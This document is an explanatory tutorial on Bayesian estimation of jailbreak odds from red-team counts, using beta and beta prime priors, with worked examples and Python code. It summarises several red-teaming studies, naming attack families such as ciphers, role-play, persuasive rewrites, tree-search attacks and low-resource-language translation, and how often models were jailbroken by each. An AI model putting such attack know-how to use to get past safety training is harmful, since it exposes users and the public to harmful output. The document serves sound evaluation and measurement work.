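# Beta prime priors on the odds of jailbreak success: updating from red-team pass and fail counts

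## What does a red-team log record, and what are odds?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it for AI as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this work consists of jailbreaking, in which a tester tries to get the model to help with something harmful that its developer trained it to refuse. Automated tools can run thousands of these attacks in one campaign, and someone then has to estimate from the results how likely the model is to comply.

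Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises the distribution as evidence comes in. The unknown quantity may be the probability that an attack succeeds, or it may be the odds, which express the same information on another scale. The standard distribution for an unknown probability is the beta distribution, and its counterpart for unknown odds is the beta prime distribution. To update either one, we add the counts of successful and failed attacks to its two parameters. This arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in knowing what the numbers refer to.

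### From attacks to two counts

A *request* is the harmful task that an attacker tries to get done, such as writing a guide to building a phishing site. An *attempt* is one attack on the model and one judged response, and a red team may make many attempts at the same request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an attempt as a pipeline. An attacker, often a program, turns the request into a prompt, and the model under test responds. A *judge* then looks at the request and the response and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as a search for phrases like "I can't help") or another language model.

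Deciding whether an attack succeeded takes judgment. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 requests and counted a jailbreak only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, rated the response as harmful. Franco read a sample of the confirmed cases by hand and found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful material, which makes them jailbreaks. An empty response counts in the model's favour because it can't be harmful, and one of the three models, Fable 5, returned an empty response to about 44% of the attempts in the study's main comparison.

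The word "success" is ambiguous here, so it is safer to avoid it. In an "attack success rate", a success for the attacker is a failed safety test for the model, while statistics textbooks use "success" for whichever outcome they are counting. An attempt ends in a *jailbreak* when the model fails the safety test and in a *hold* when it passes. We write s for the number of jailbreaks, h for the number of holds, and n = s + h for the number of attempts.

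Reducing a log to s and h discards nearly everything in it, including the wording of the prompts, the order of events and what the model wrote. The two counts are still enough to estimate a single probability of jailbreak if the attempts are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every attempt has the same probability of ending in a jailbreak and no attempt affects another. Any two sequences with the same counts are then equally probable, so the order gives no information about that probability. Real logs often violate this condition, because some requests are easier than others or because the attacker learns from each refusal.

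In an invented example, a red team makes 50 attempts on a model. For each attempt, it draws a new request at random from a large pool, applies the same attack method in a new conversation, and uses the same judge. The log records 2 jailbreaks and 48 holds, so s = 2, h = 48 and n = 50.

### Rate, odds and log odds

The *jailbreak rate*, p, is the probability that an attempt ends in a jailbreak. The red team can't observe p directly, so it estimates p from the share of its attempts that ended in a jailbreak, here 2 out of 50, or 4%.

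The *odds*, r, are the probability of a jailbreak divided by the probability of a hold:

r = p / (1 − p), and going back, p = r / (1 + r).

In the example, the observed odds of a jailbreak are 2 to 48, which is 1 to 24, or about 0.042. Odds differ from chances, though people often use the words interchangeably. Odds of 1 to 24 correspond to a chance of 1 in 25, because the denominator of the odds excludes the jailbreaks.

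The *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when a jailbreak and a hold are equally likely, positive when a jailbreak is more likely, and negative when a hold is more likely.

| Jailbreak rate p | Jailbreaks to holds | Odds r | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
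| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 | 2.20 |

For rare events, the rate and the odds are almost the same number. At a rate of 1% they differ by about one part in a hundred, so confusing them does no harm. At 10% the gap is noticeable, and above 50% the odds exceed 1 and grow without limit, while a rate can never exceed 1. The log odds have no limit in either direction, and swapping the jailbreaks and the holds only flips their sign, as the rows for 10% and 90% show. Dividing one model's odds by another's gives an *odds ratio*, a common measure of how far apart two models are.

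### What the rate belongs to

It is natural to speak of "the model's jailbreak rate", and strictly speaking there is no such thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, start from the observation that an attack success rate is an estimate, and ask what it is an estimate of. Their answer is what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has these components:

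- success criteria, which define the responses that count as undesirable for a given request;
- a goal distribution, which fixes the requests an attacker might make and how often each one turns up;
- conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, and whatever else governs the attack.

A goal distribution and success criteria, together with a particular system and its settings, determine the number that a log estimates, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. The settings include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature (how much randomness goes into each response). The red team doesn't have direct access to the goal distribution or the success criteria, so it uses a finite list of requests in place of the first and a judge in place of the second. If the judge makes no mistakes, p is the attack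 success probability for a single attempt. Otherwise, p needs a correction.

The measured jailbreak rate for Fable 5 depends heavily on the attack. Franco tried six fixed disguises on every request, including ciphers, role-play and splitting the text into pieces, and recorded 17 jailbreaks in 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. Rewriting each request once as a persuasive appeal produced 33 in 7,826, or 0.42%. A search method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacker model tries many prompts and develops the promising ones, produced 393 in 7,826, or 5.02%. The rate also depends on the judging rule. With the persuasion and tree-search results pooled, it is 0.82% if all five judges must agree, 2.72% if four must, and 4.45% if one is enough. All of these are correct measures of how often Fable 5 is jailbroken, though they span two orders of magnitude.

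In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from experiments on three small open-weight models that a reported success rate depends jointly on the judge, the attack settings and the model settings. In their most striking case, an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

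So p is specific to the combination of how attacks are chosen, the model and its settings, and the judge. In the example of 50 attempts, p is the success rate of that attack against that model as configured, on requests from that pool, as scored by that judge. "The model's jailbreak rate" is acceptable shorthand as long as none of these changes.

### One attempt or many

An attacker who fails can try again, and many published figures take this into account. The *attack success rate at N* (ASR@N) is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts is a jailbreak. With N = 1 it is the ordinary per-attempt rate averaged over the requests. For larger N it can be a very different number. If the attempts at a request are independent and each has rate p, all N of them hold with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one jailbreak is

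1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% success rate per attempt, which gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. If every request in the pool had a 4% rate, ASR@10 would be 34% and ASR@50 would be 87%, even though the model would be equally vulnerable on each attempt.

The effect is easy to produce with real models. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their language-model judge found no jailbreaks when they took one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one jailbreak for half of the requests.

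Both kinds of figure are called "attack success rate", and some published work compares one kind with the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the second had one. A request that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of producing at least one jailbreak in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both scores may well be accurate, but we can't tell from them which attack is better.

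In the Fable 5 tree-search results, one logged "attempt" is an entire search, up to three rounds deep, with several prompts and responses. The 5.02% is therefore more like an ASR@N than a per-attempt rate, and some of its lead over one-shot persuasion must come from the extra tries. Comparing persuasion (0.42%) with the fixed disguises (0.04%) is cleaner, because each of those attempts used a single prompt. Using counts from a published log in a formula requires knowing what one row of the log represents. Below, p and r always refer to a single attempt.

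### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The *prior* is the distribution for the unknown rate before the log is taken into account, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. The *likelihood* connects them. It is the probability of the observed log, viewed as a function of the rate. For i.i.d. attempts it is a product with one factor of p for each jailbreak and one factor of 1 − p for each hold:

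likelihood = p^s (1 − p)^h.

In the example, the likelihood is p²(1 − p)⁴⁸, where p is the model's jailbreak rate. It is largest at the observed share, p = 4%, but other rates are also plausible. A model with a rate of 4% would produce exactly 2 jailbreaks in 50 attempts about 28% of the time, compared with 19% at a rate of 2%, 14% at 8%, and about 0.1% at 20%. The log is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 20%, but hardly any evidence for 4% over 2%.

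Bayes' rule states that the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For most priors that product has no neat form and a computer has to work it out numerically. The beta distribution is an exception. Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers, has a density proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1),

which has the same form as the likelihood. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + h). A prior whose posterior always belongs to the same family is *conjugate*, and updating it only changes its parameters. Feng and colleagues use this rule for jailbreak attempts and point out that the update depends on nothing but the two counts.

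Since a and s enter the posterior only as a sum, a acts like a number of jailbreaks seen before the log began, and b like a number of holds. These *pseudo-counts* need not be whole numbers. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), the share of jailbreaks among these imaginary attempts. For a given prior mean, the larger a + b is, the less new results shift the mean. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both have a mean of 10%, but the first is equivalent to 10 earlier attempts and the second to 100. After 2 jailbreaks and 48 holds, Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(3, 57), with a mean of 5%, while Beta(10, 90) becomes Beta(12, 138), with a mean of 8%.

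The odds r are a function of the rate p, so any distribution for p determines a distribution for r. When p has the distribution Beta(a, b), r has the beta prime distribution, BetaPrime(a, b), with the same two parameters.

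## How do pass and fail counts update a beta prime prior?

We can derive the update with a little calculus by writing the rate p in terms of the odds r, as p = r / (1 + r) and 1 − p = 1 / (1 + r). The same integral also gives the mean, the variance and the forecast for future attempts.

### The density of the odds

Suppose that the jailbreak rate p has the distribution Beta(a, b). Written out in full, its density is

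p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b).

The divisor B(a, b), known as the *beta function*, is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. For whole numbers it is (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!, so B(1, 1) = 1 and B(3, 49) = 1/62,475. For other values, the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, replaces the factorials, giving B(a, b) = Γ(a) Γ(b) / Γ(a + b).

Replacing p by r / (1 + r) in this formula is not quite enough. A density is probability per unit of length, and the move from rates to odds stretches some parts of the scale far more than others. Rates between 0.90 and 0.91 become odds between 9 and about 10.1, so the same probability is spread over a stretch roughly a hundred times as long. Near zero there is hardly any stretching. The derivative dp/dr = 1 / (1 + r)² corrects for this, and the density of r is

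[r / (1 + r)]^(a−1) × [1 / (1 + r)]^(b−1) × 1 / (1 + r)² ÷ B(a, b).

The powers of 1 + r in the denominators add up to (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 2 = a + b, which leaves

f(r) = r^(a−1) (1 + r)^(−a−b) / B(a, b), for r > 0.

This is the density of BetaPrime(a, b). The LibreTexts chapter *The Beta Prime Distribution* has the same proof, though it uses "odds ratio" to mean r itself, not a comparison of two models.

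With a = b = 1, the density is 1 / (1 + r)², and the probability that the odds lie below x is x / (1 + x). Half of the probability is therefore below odds of 1 and nine tenths is below odds of 9, as it must be if every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The running example starts from BetaPrime(1, 1) because it keeps the arithmetic simple, though it may not suit a red team.

### Adding the counts

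The likelihood, p^s (1 − p)^h, also has to be a function of r. Replacing p by r / (1 + r) and 1 − p by 1 / (1 + r) gives

likelihood = r^s (1 + r)^(−n).

The likelihood is the probability of the red-team log for a given model. That probability is the same whether we describe the model by its rate or its odds, so the likelihood needs no correction for stretching.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the likelihood. Leaving out the constant B(a, b), the product is

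r^(a−1) (1 + r)^(−a−b) × r^s (1 + r)^(−n) = r^(a+s−1) (1 + r)^(−(a+s)−(b+h)),

since n = s + h. The right-hand side has the form of a beta prime density with a + s in place of a and b + h in place of b. A density must integrate to 1, so the missing constant can only be 1 / B(a + s, b + h). The posterior is therefore

BetaPrime(a + s, b + h).

The parameter b grows by h, even though n appears in the likelihood. The exponent of 1 + r contains the sum of the two parameters. That sum grows by n, but s of the increase comes from the first parameter, which leaves h for b.

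In the running example, 2 jailbreaks and 48 holds turn BetaPrime(1, 1) into BetaPrime(3, 49), whose density is 62,475 r² (1 + r)^(−52). Updating the rate from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(3, 49) and then converting to odds gives the same distribution.

Adding the pass and fail counts to a and b gives the posterior only when the prior has no scale factor on the odds r. Laurent (2019), in *The Beta distribution of the third kind (or generalised Beta prime)*, starts from a version of the beta prime distribution that multiplies the odds by a constant λ. Its density contains powers of 1 + r/λ. When λ is not 1, these do not combine with the powers of 1 + r in the likelihood, so the posterior falls outside the beta prime family, in a larger four-parameter family that Laurent describes. A red team can shift its prior towards lower odds and keep the simple update by changing a and b instead of adding a scale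 factor.

### Batches, order and stopping

Red-team results often arrive in batches. Suppose the 50 attempts came as a batch of 20 with 2 jailbreaks and a batch of 30 with none. Updating on the batch of 20 first takes the distribution from BetaPrime(1, 1) to BetaPrime(3, 19) and then to BetaPrime(3, 49). The reverse order goes through BetaPrime(1, 31) and also ends at BetaPrime(3, 49). The mean odds after one batch are very different, at 3/18 ≈ 0.167 and 1/30 ≈ 0.033 respectively, but the final posterior is the same because each update only adds counts. If one batch later turns out to be faulty, for instance because the attack script sent empty prompts, subtracting its counts removes its effect exactly.

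The batches must share one jailbreak rate. If the developer patches the model between batches, the summed counts don't reflect the jailbreak rate of either version.

The general theory comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They wanted families of priors that were easy to update, flexible enough to express a decision maker's beliefs, and simple to interpret. To build them, they took the formula for the likelihood and treated the counts as parameters and the unknown rate as the variable. They called the result a conjugate family and proved that such a prior combines with a sample in the same way that two samples combine with each other. (The statistician George Barnard had a similar idea independently.) For yes-or-no trials, combining means adding the counts. Other data can follow a different rule. For draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and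 an unknown upper limit, the number of draws adds up, but the largest value seen so far replaces any smaller one.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also showed that the reason for stopping an experiment usually does not affect the posterior. One of their examples, in red-team terms, is a log of 10 attempts in which the third and the last are jailbreaks. The team may have planned to make 10 attempts or to stop at the second jailbreak. The standard unbiased estimate of the rate is 2/10 under the first plan and 1/9 under the second. A significance test of the hypothesis that the rate is at least one half gives a p-value of 0.0547 under the first plan and 0.0195 under the second, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level only under the second. The likelihood is proportional to r² (1 + r)^(−10) under both plans, so a BetaPrime(1, 1) prior becomes a BetaPrime(3, 9) posterior in either case.

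There is an exception when the decision to stop provides evidence about the rate that the two counts don't contain. For example, a team might stop early because a colleague has told them privately that the model is easy to break.

### Mean, mode and interval

The mean of r is the integral of r times its density. Multiplying by r raises the power of r by one and leaves the power of 1 + r alone, so the integrand has the form of a beta prime density with parameters a + 1 and b − 1, whose sum is still a + b. Its integral must be B(a + 1, b − 1), and

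mean of r = B(a + 1, b − 1) / B(a, b) = a / (b − 1), for b > 1.

When b is 1 or less the mean is infinite, because very large odds keep too much probability. Multiplying by r a second time gives the mean of r², which is a(a + 1) / [(b − 1)(b − 2)], and subtracting the square of the mean leaves

variance of r = a(a + b − 1) / [(b − 2)(b − 1)²], for b > 2.

LibreTexts shows by the same argument that the mean of r^t is B(a + t, b − t) / B(a, b) for any power t between −a and b.

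The *mode* is the value at which the density is highest. The slope of the density has the same sign as (a − 1) − (b + 1)r, so for a of at least 1 the density rises up to

mode of r = (a − 1) / (b + 1)

and falls from there on. When a = 1 the mode is 0. When a is less than 1 the density grows without limit as r approaches 0, and there is no peak to report.

For BetaPrime(3, 49), the mean odds are 3/48 = 0.0625, or 1 jailbreak to 16 holds. The mode is 2/50 = 0.04. It matches the observed jailbreak rate of 2 in 50 only by coincidence, because starting from BetaPrime(1, 1) gives a mode of s / (h + 2), which equals s / n only when s is 0 or 2. The variance is 3 × 51 / (47 × 48²) ≈ 0.00141, so the standard deviation is about 0.038.

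An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean would run from −0.013 to 0.138, and negative odds are impossible. The distribution is lopsided, with a long tail to the right, so it is better to build the interval from quantiles. The x% quantile is the value with x% of the probability below it. Since the odds always rise when the rate rises, the same x% of the probability lies below the corresponding odds, and converting a quantile takes one step:

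quantile of r = q / (1 − q), where q is the same quantile of Beta(a, b).

This doesn't work for means or modes. The mean of Beta(3, 49) is 3/52, which converts to odds of 3/49, slightly below the mean odds of 3/48.

The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta(3, 49) are 0.0123 and 0.1346, which convert to odds of 0.0125 and 0.156. Given the prior and the i.i.d. assumption, there is a 95% probability that the odds lie between these values, or between about 1 to 80 and 1 to 6.4. The median odds are 0.055, between the mode and the mean. The upper limit is more than twelve times the lower one, so 50 attempts with 2 jailbreaks leave a lot of uncertainty about the odds.

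Most statistical software can compute beta quantiles, but in 1961 readers had to look them up in printed tables. Raiffa and Schlaifer showed how to instead use the more common tables of the binomial distribution, which describes the number of jailbreaks in a fixed number of attempts at a known rate. For whole-number a and b, the probability under Beta(a, b) that the rate exceeds x equals the probability of at most a − 1 jailbreaks in a + b − 1 attempts at rate x. This equality is still a handy check. In the example, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 10%, or equivalently that the odds exceed 1 to 9, is 10.4%, the same as the probability of at most 2 jailbreaks in 51 attempts at a rate of 10%.

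### A ratio of two gammas

The beta prime distribution can also be constructed from two gamma distributions, which explains some of these formulas. The standard gamma distribution Gamma(a) has density y^(a−1) e^(−y) / Γ(a) for y > 0. If a is a whole number, it is the distribution of the waiting time for the a-th event in a random stream that averages one event per unit of time. If Y and Z are independent draws from Gamma(a) and Gamma(b), then Y / Z has the distribution BetaPrime(a, b).

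To prove this, hold Z fixed at z. The ratio r = Y / z then has density z (rz)^(a−1) e^(−rz) / Γ(a). Averaging over the possible values of z means multiplying by the density of Z and integrating:

r^(a−1) / [Γ(a) Γ(b)] × ∫ z^(a+b−1) e^(−(1+r)z) dz.

The integral from zero to infinity equals Γ(a + b) / (1 + r)^(a+b). Substituting this value gives the beta prime density, r^(a−1) (1 + r)^(−a−b) / B(a, b).

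Adding independent standard gamma quantities adds their parameters, so each jailbreak extends the waiting time in the numerator, Y, by one event, and each hold does the same for the denominator, Z. As the counts grow, both waiting times vary less relative to their size, so their ratio also varies less. The mean of the ratio is a / (b − 1) because the average of Y is a and the average of 1/Z is 1 / (b − 1). The average of 1/Z is larger than 1/b because occasional small values of Z make 1/Z very large.

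The construction lets us sample the odds by drawing two gamma values and dividing one by the other. Another way is to draw a rate u from Beta(a, b) and compute u / (1 − u), as Laurent's post does in R. Laurent's R package *gbeta* (2020) has functions for the density, quantiles and random draws. The Python code below does the calculations for the running example.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta
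from scipy.special import betaln

a, b = 1 + 2, 1 + 48          # BetaPrime(1, 1) plus 2 jailbreaks, 48 holds

q = beta.ppf([0.025, 0.5, 0.975], a, b)
print(q / (1 - q))            # about 0.0125, 0.055, 0.156

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
r = rng.gamma(a, size=100_000) / rng.gamma(b, size=100_000)
print(r.mean(), r.std())      # close to 0.0625 and 0.038

N = 100                       # chance of no jailbreak in N more attempts
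print(np.exp(betaln(a, b + N) - betaln(a, b)))   # 0.037
print(np.mean((1 + r) ** -N))                    # close to 0.037
```

Samples help with quantities that have no convenient formula, because any function of the odds can be computed for each draw and the results averaged or sorted. The mean and the interval have exact answers, so they don't require samples.

If r has the distribution BetaPrime(a, b), then 1/r, the odds of a hold, has the distribution BetaPrime(b, a). A team that counted holds as successes in the same log would get BetaPrime(49, 3) from the same uniform prior, with a mean of 49/2, or 24.5 holds per jailbreak.

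### Older names

In older books, the beta prime distribution appears as the inverted beta distribution or the beta distribution of the second kind, and it belongs to type VI in Karl Pearson's classification of curves. "Inverted beta" is ambiguous because Raiffa and Schlaifer used it for two different distributions. Their "inverted-beta-2" has a scale parameter, and when that parameter is 1 it is the beta prime distribution. Their "inverted-beta-1" applies to 1/p, the average number of attempts per jailbreak, which is always one more than the odds of a hold. In the running example its mean is 51/2 = 25.5 attempts, one more than the 24.5 holds above.

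Readers can also misread their notation. They describe a beta distribution by r and n, where r is the parameter called a here and n is a + b, so in their book Beta(3, 49) has parameters 3 and 52.

### The chance of a clean run

A developer may want to know how likely the model is to get through the next N attempts without a single jailbreak. If the odds were known, the answer would be (1 − p)^N = (1 + r)^(−N). As they are unknown, this probability has to be averaged over the posterior. Multiplying the density by (1 + r)^(−N) only changes the exponent of 1 + r, and the integral has the same form as before:

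P(no jailbreak in N attempts) = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b),

where a and b are the posterior parameters. This is a special case of the *beta-binomial* distribution, which gives the probability of every possible number of jailbreaks in N future attempts when the rate has a beta distribution. The formula assumes that the new attempts come from the same process as the old ones, with the same kind of attack, pool of requests, model settings and judge.

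For BetaPrime(3, 49) and N = 100, nearly all the factorials cancel:

(49 × 50 × 51) / (149 × 150 × 151) ≈ 0.037.

The chance of a clean run is 3.7%. Treating the mean rate, 3/52 or about 5.8%, as known gives (49/52)^100 ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26%, which is too low by a factor of 14.

| Further attempts N | Chance of no jailbreak, averaged over the posterior | Chance if the rate were exactly 3/52 |
|---|---|---|
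| 1 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.26% |
| 500 | 0.075% | about 1 in 8 trillion |

The gap arises because long clean runs come mostly from models with a low rate. At a rate of 1%, 100 holds in a row have a probability of 37%. At the mean rate the probability is 0.26%, and at 10% it is below 0.003%. Rates above the mean can't offset the rates below it, because the probability at the mean is already close to zero and has little room to fall. Rates below 2% have only 8% of the posterior probability in the example, yet they account for 58% of the chance of a clean run. For N above 1, (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so its average over p is at least its value at the average p.

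The same gap appears if the attempts are taken one at a time. The chance that the next attempt is a hold is 49/52. If it is, the posterior becomes BetaPrime(3, 50) and the chance of a hold on the following attempt rises to 50/53. After 99 holds in a row, it is 148/151, or 98%. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives 3.7% again. The shortcut uses 49/52 for every attempt, which ignores what the red team would learn about the model from each hold.

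The shortcut gives the correct expected number of jailbreaks, about 5.8 in 100 attempts, but understates how much the actual number may vary. The standard deviation is 2.3 if the rate is exactly 3/52, but 3.9 once uncertainty about the rate is included. A red team that treats its estimated rate as exact will therefore see both clean runs and runs with many jailbreaks more often than it expects.

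## What does a prior on the odds add to a beta prior on the rate?

A BetaPrime(a, b) prior on the odds adds no information to a Beta(a, b) prior on the rate, because they are the same prior expressed in different coordinates. They give the same probability for every event and the same forecasts, both before and after updating on the red-team log. However, converting the mean odds to a rate doesn't give the mean rate, just as converting several cars' average miles per gallon to litres per 100 kilometres doesn't give their average in those units.

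### One prior in two coordinates

Each rate below 1 corresponds to exactly one value of the odds, so any statement about the odds is equivalent to a statement about the rate. The two priors give equivalent statements the same probability, because the beta prime is by definition the distribution of the odds when the rate has a beta distribution.

For the posterior, write π(p) for the beta density, f(r) for the beta prime density and L for the likelihood. The change of variable r = p / (1 − p) turns f(r) dr into π(p) dp, and L has the same value at r as at the matching p. Therefore

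P(r in A | log) = ∫_A f(r) L dr / ∫ f(r) L dr = ∫_A* π(p) L dp / ∫ π(p) L dp = P(p in A* | log).

Taking A to be the interval between two quantiles shows that quantile intervals convert exactly. Forecasts also stay the same. To find the probability of a future result, such as 3 jailbreaks in the next 20 attempts, the analyst averages its probability at each possible rate over the posterior, and switching from the rate to the odds doesn't change that average. None of these steps relies on the beta family, so the result holds for any prior that the analyst converts correctly. Two analysts who use the same log and likelihood on different scales can disagree only if their priors differ after conversion to the same scale.

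Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, put a separate beta prior on the refusal rate of each of 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and updated each prior with repeated responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They summarised the set by the number of prompts with a refusal rate above some threshold, the lowest refusal rate and the average rate. Rewriting their analysis in odds would not change the threshold count, since a refusal rate above 95% is the same as odds of refusal above 19. The prompt with the lowest rate would also have the lowest odds. Only the average would change, because averaging the 100 odds gives a different result from converting the average rate to odds.

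Switching to the odds also doesn't improve the fit of a bad beta prior. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attempt to extrapolate beyond 100 attempts per request with the method of Feng and colleagues, which treats the requests' jailbreak rates as draws from a beta distribution. Some requests produced a jailbreak on nearly every attempt, while many others rarely or never did. Even with a lump of probability added at a rate of zero, the fitted curve missed the measured result it was meant to extrapolate from. A beta prime distribution for the odds, with the same lump at zero, would have missed it by the same amount. A better fit requires a different family of distributions, whether the prior is on the rate or the odds.

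### Summaries that do not convert

Converting the mean rate to odds does not give the mean odds, because the odds are a convex function of the rate, meaning they rise faster as the rate goes up. Suppose a model's rate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The odds are then 1 or 9, with a mean of 5. The mean rate is 70%, which gives odds of 2.33. The mean odds exceed the odds at the mean rate unless the rate is known exactly.

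For BetaPrime(a, b), the mean odds are a / (b − 1) and the odds at the mean rate are a / b. These differ by only 2% in the running example. The relative gap depends only on b, so it is largest when there are few holds. With 45 jailbreaks and 5 holds, the uniform prior gives BetaPrime(46, 6), so the mean odds are 9.2 and the odds at the mean rate are 7.7.

The mode moves because the density of the odds equals the density of the rate p times (1 − p)², which corrects for the stretching of the scale. This factor shrinks as the rate rises, so the peak shifts towards lower odds. It also changes the *highest-density interval*, the highest-density values that together contain, say, 95% of the probability. When the density has a single peak, this is the shortest 95% interval, and the shortest interval on one scale may not be the shortest on the other.

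| Summary of the running example | Rate | Rate summary converted to odds | Computed directly on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0577 | 0.0612 | 0.0625 |
| Mode | 0.0400 | 0.0417 | 0.0400 |
| Median | 0.0521 | 0.0549 | 0.0549 |
| 95% quantile interval | 0.0123 to 0.135 | 0.0125 to 0.156 | 0.0125 to 0.156 |
| 95% highest-density interval | 0.0064 to 0.121 | 0.0065 to 0.137 | 0.0057 to 0.136 |

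The highest-density intervals for the rate and the odds both contain 95% of the posterior probability, so both are valid. But a report that gives only one has to state its scale, because converting it to the other scale gives an interval that is no longer the highest-density one.

### How long until the next jailbreak?

The odds have a concrete meaning that the rate lacks: they are the expected number of jailbreaks before the next hold. At a known rate p, the next k attempts are all jailbreaks with probability p^k. Adding these probabilities for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of jailbreaks before a hold:

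p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p) = r.

By the same argument, 1/r is the expected number of holds before the first jailbreak. A red team usually cares more about this number, since it measures how long an attacker has to keep trying.

When the rate is uncertain, the expected wait is the posterior mean of 1/r, which is b / (a − 1), or 24.5 holds in the running example. Inverting the mean odds of 0.0625 gives 16 holds, and using the mean rate gives 16.3. Both results are about a third too low, because a low rate lengthens the wait by more than a high rate shortens it. For example, if the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the expected number of holds is 99 or 9, with a mean of 54. At the average rate of 5.5%, it is 17.

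The full distribution of the wait is a *beta negative binomial* distribution. If K is the number of holds before the next jailbreak, then K = k has probability p(1 − p)^k at a known rate. Averaging over the posterior gives

P(K = k) = B(a + 1, b + k) / B(a, b).

More generally, the number of holds before the m-th jailbreak has a mean of m × b / (a − 1). For the second jailbreak in the running example, this gives 49 holds, or two waits that average 24.5 each. We can check the second wait by updating after the first jailbreak. If k holds came before that jailbreak, the posterior is BetaPrime(4, 49 + k), and the expected further wait is (49 + k)/3. Replacing k with its mean of 24.5 gives 24.5 again.

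The mean is a poor guide to a typical wait. In the running example, there is an even chance that the next jailbreak comes after 12 holds or fewer, and about a 5% chance that it comes after more than 85. The standard deviation of the wait is 43 holds, compared with 17 if the rate were exactly 3/52.

Published red-team results do include waiting times, though often with a cap. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses average total attempts, which counts the attempts up to the first success if an attack succeeds and the full budget if it fails. The budget is five in the main results. The cap makes the measure much less sensitive to uncertainty about the rate. For the running example with a budget of five, the expected number of attempts is 4.46 whether we average over the posterior or treat the mean rate as exact. But the cap also gives a model that would have been jailbroken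 on the sixth attempt the same score as one that would have resisted thousands.

Waiting times can also be expressed in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. If every attempt costs the same amount c and the attacker needs only one jailbreak, the expected cost at known odds r is c(1 + 1/r). Averaging this over the uncertainty in r gives 25.5c for the running example. Plugging in the mean odds instead gives 17c, which underestimates the expected cost.

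### When the mean odds are infinite

Suppose a red team makes 50 jailbreak attempts on a poorly protected model and all 50 succeed. The uniform prior then gives a BetaPrime(51, 1) posterior on the odds, whose mean is infinite because b is 1. The posterior on the rate looks ordinary, with a mean of 98.1% and a 95% interval from 93.0% to 99.95%. On the odds scale, the same interval runs from 13 to about 2,000.

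This posterior has an infinite mean because its right tail is heavy. The probability that the odds exceed a large number x is about 51/x, so doubling x only halves it. Odds between 10,000 and 20,000 add about 35 to the mean, and so does each later doubling. In general, the tail probability falls roughly as 1/x^b, so the mean is finite only if b > 1 and the variance only if b > 2.

The probability that at least k more jailbreaks come before the next hold is 51 / (51 + k), so there is a 50% chance of at least 51 and a 1% chance of at least 5,049. Random sampling can hide the infinite mean, because the average of any finite set of draws is finite. That average varies from run to run and tends to grow with the number of draws.

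A single hold makes the mean finite. With 49 jailbreaks and 1 hold, the posterior is BetaPrime(50, 2), which has a mean of 50 but an infinite variance. The mean is not much use as a summary if one attempt can change it from infinity to 50. Similarly, with a uniform prior and no jailbreaks in the log, the expected number of holds before a jailbreak is infinite.

The median and a quantile interval are better summaries because they always exist and convert exactly between odds and rates. For the log with 50 jailbreaks, the median odds are 73, or a rate of 98.7%. An analyst who needs an average can use the mean of the log odds, which is finite for every beta prime distribution.

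Expected harm requires the mean rate. At a known rate p, the expected number of jailbreaks in N attempts is Np, so with an uncertain rate it is N times the posterior mean of p:

expected jailbreaks = N × a / (a + b).

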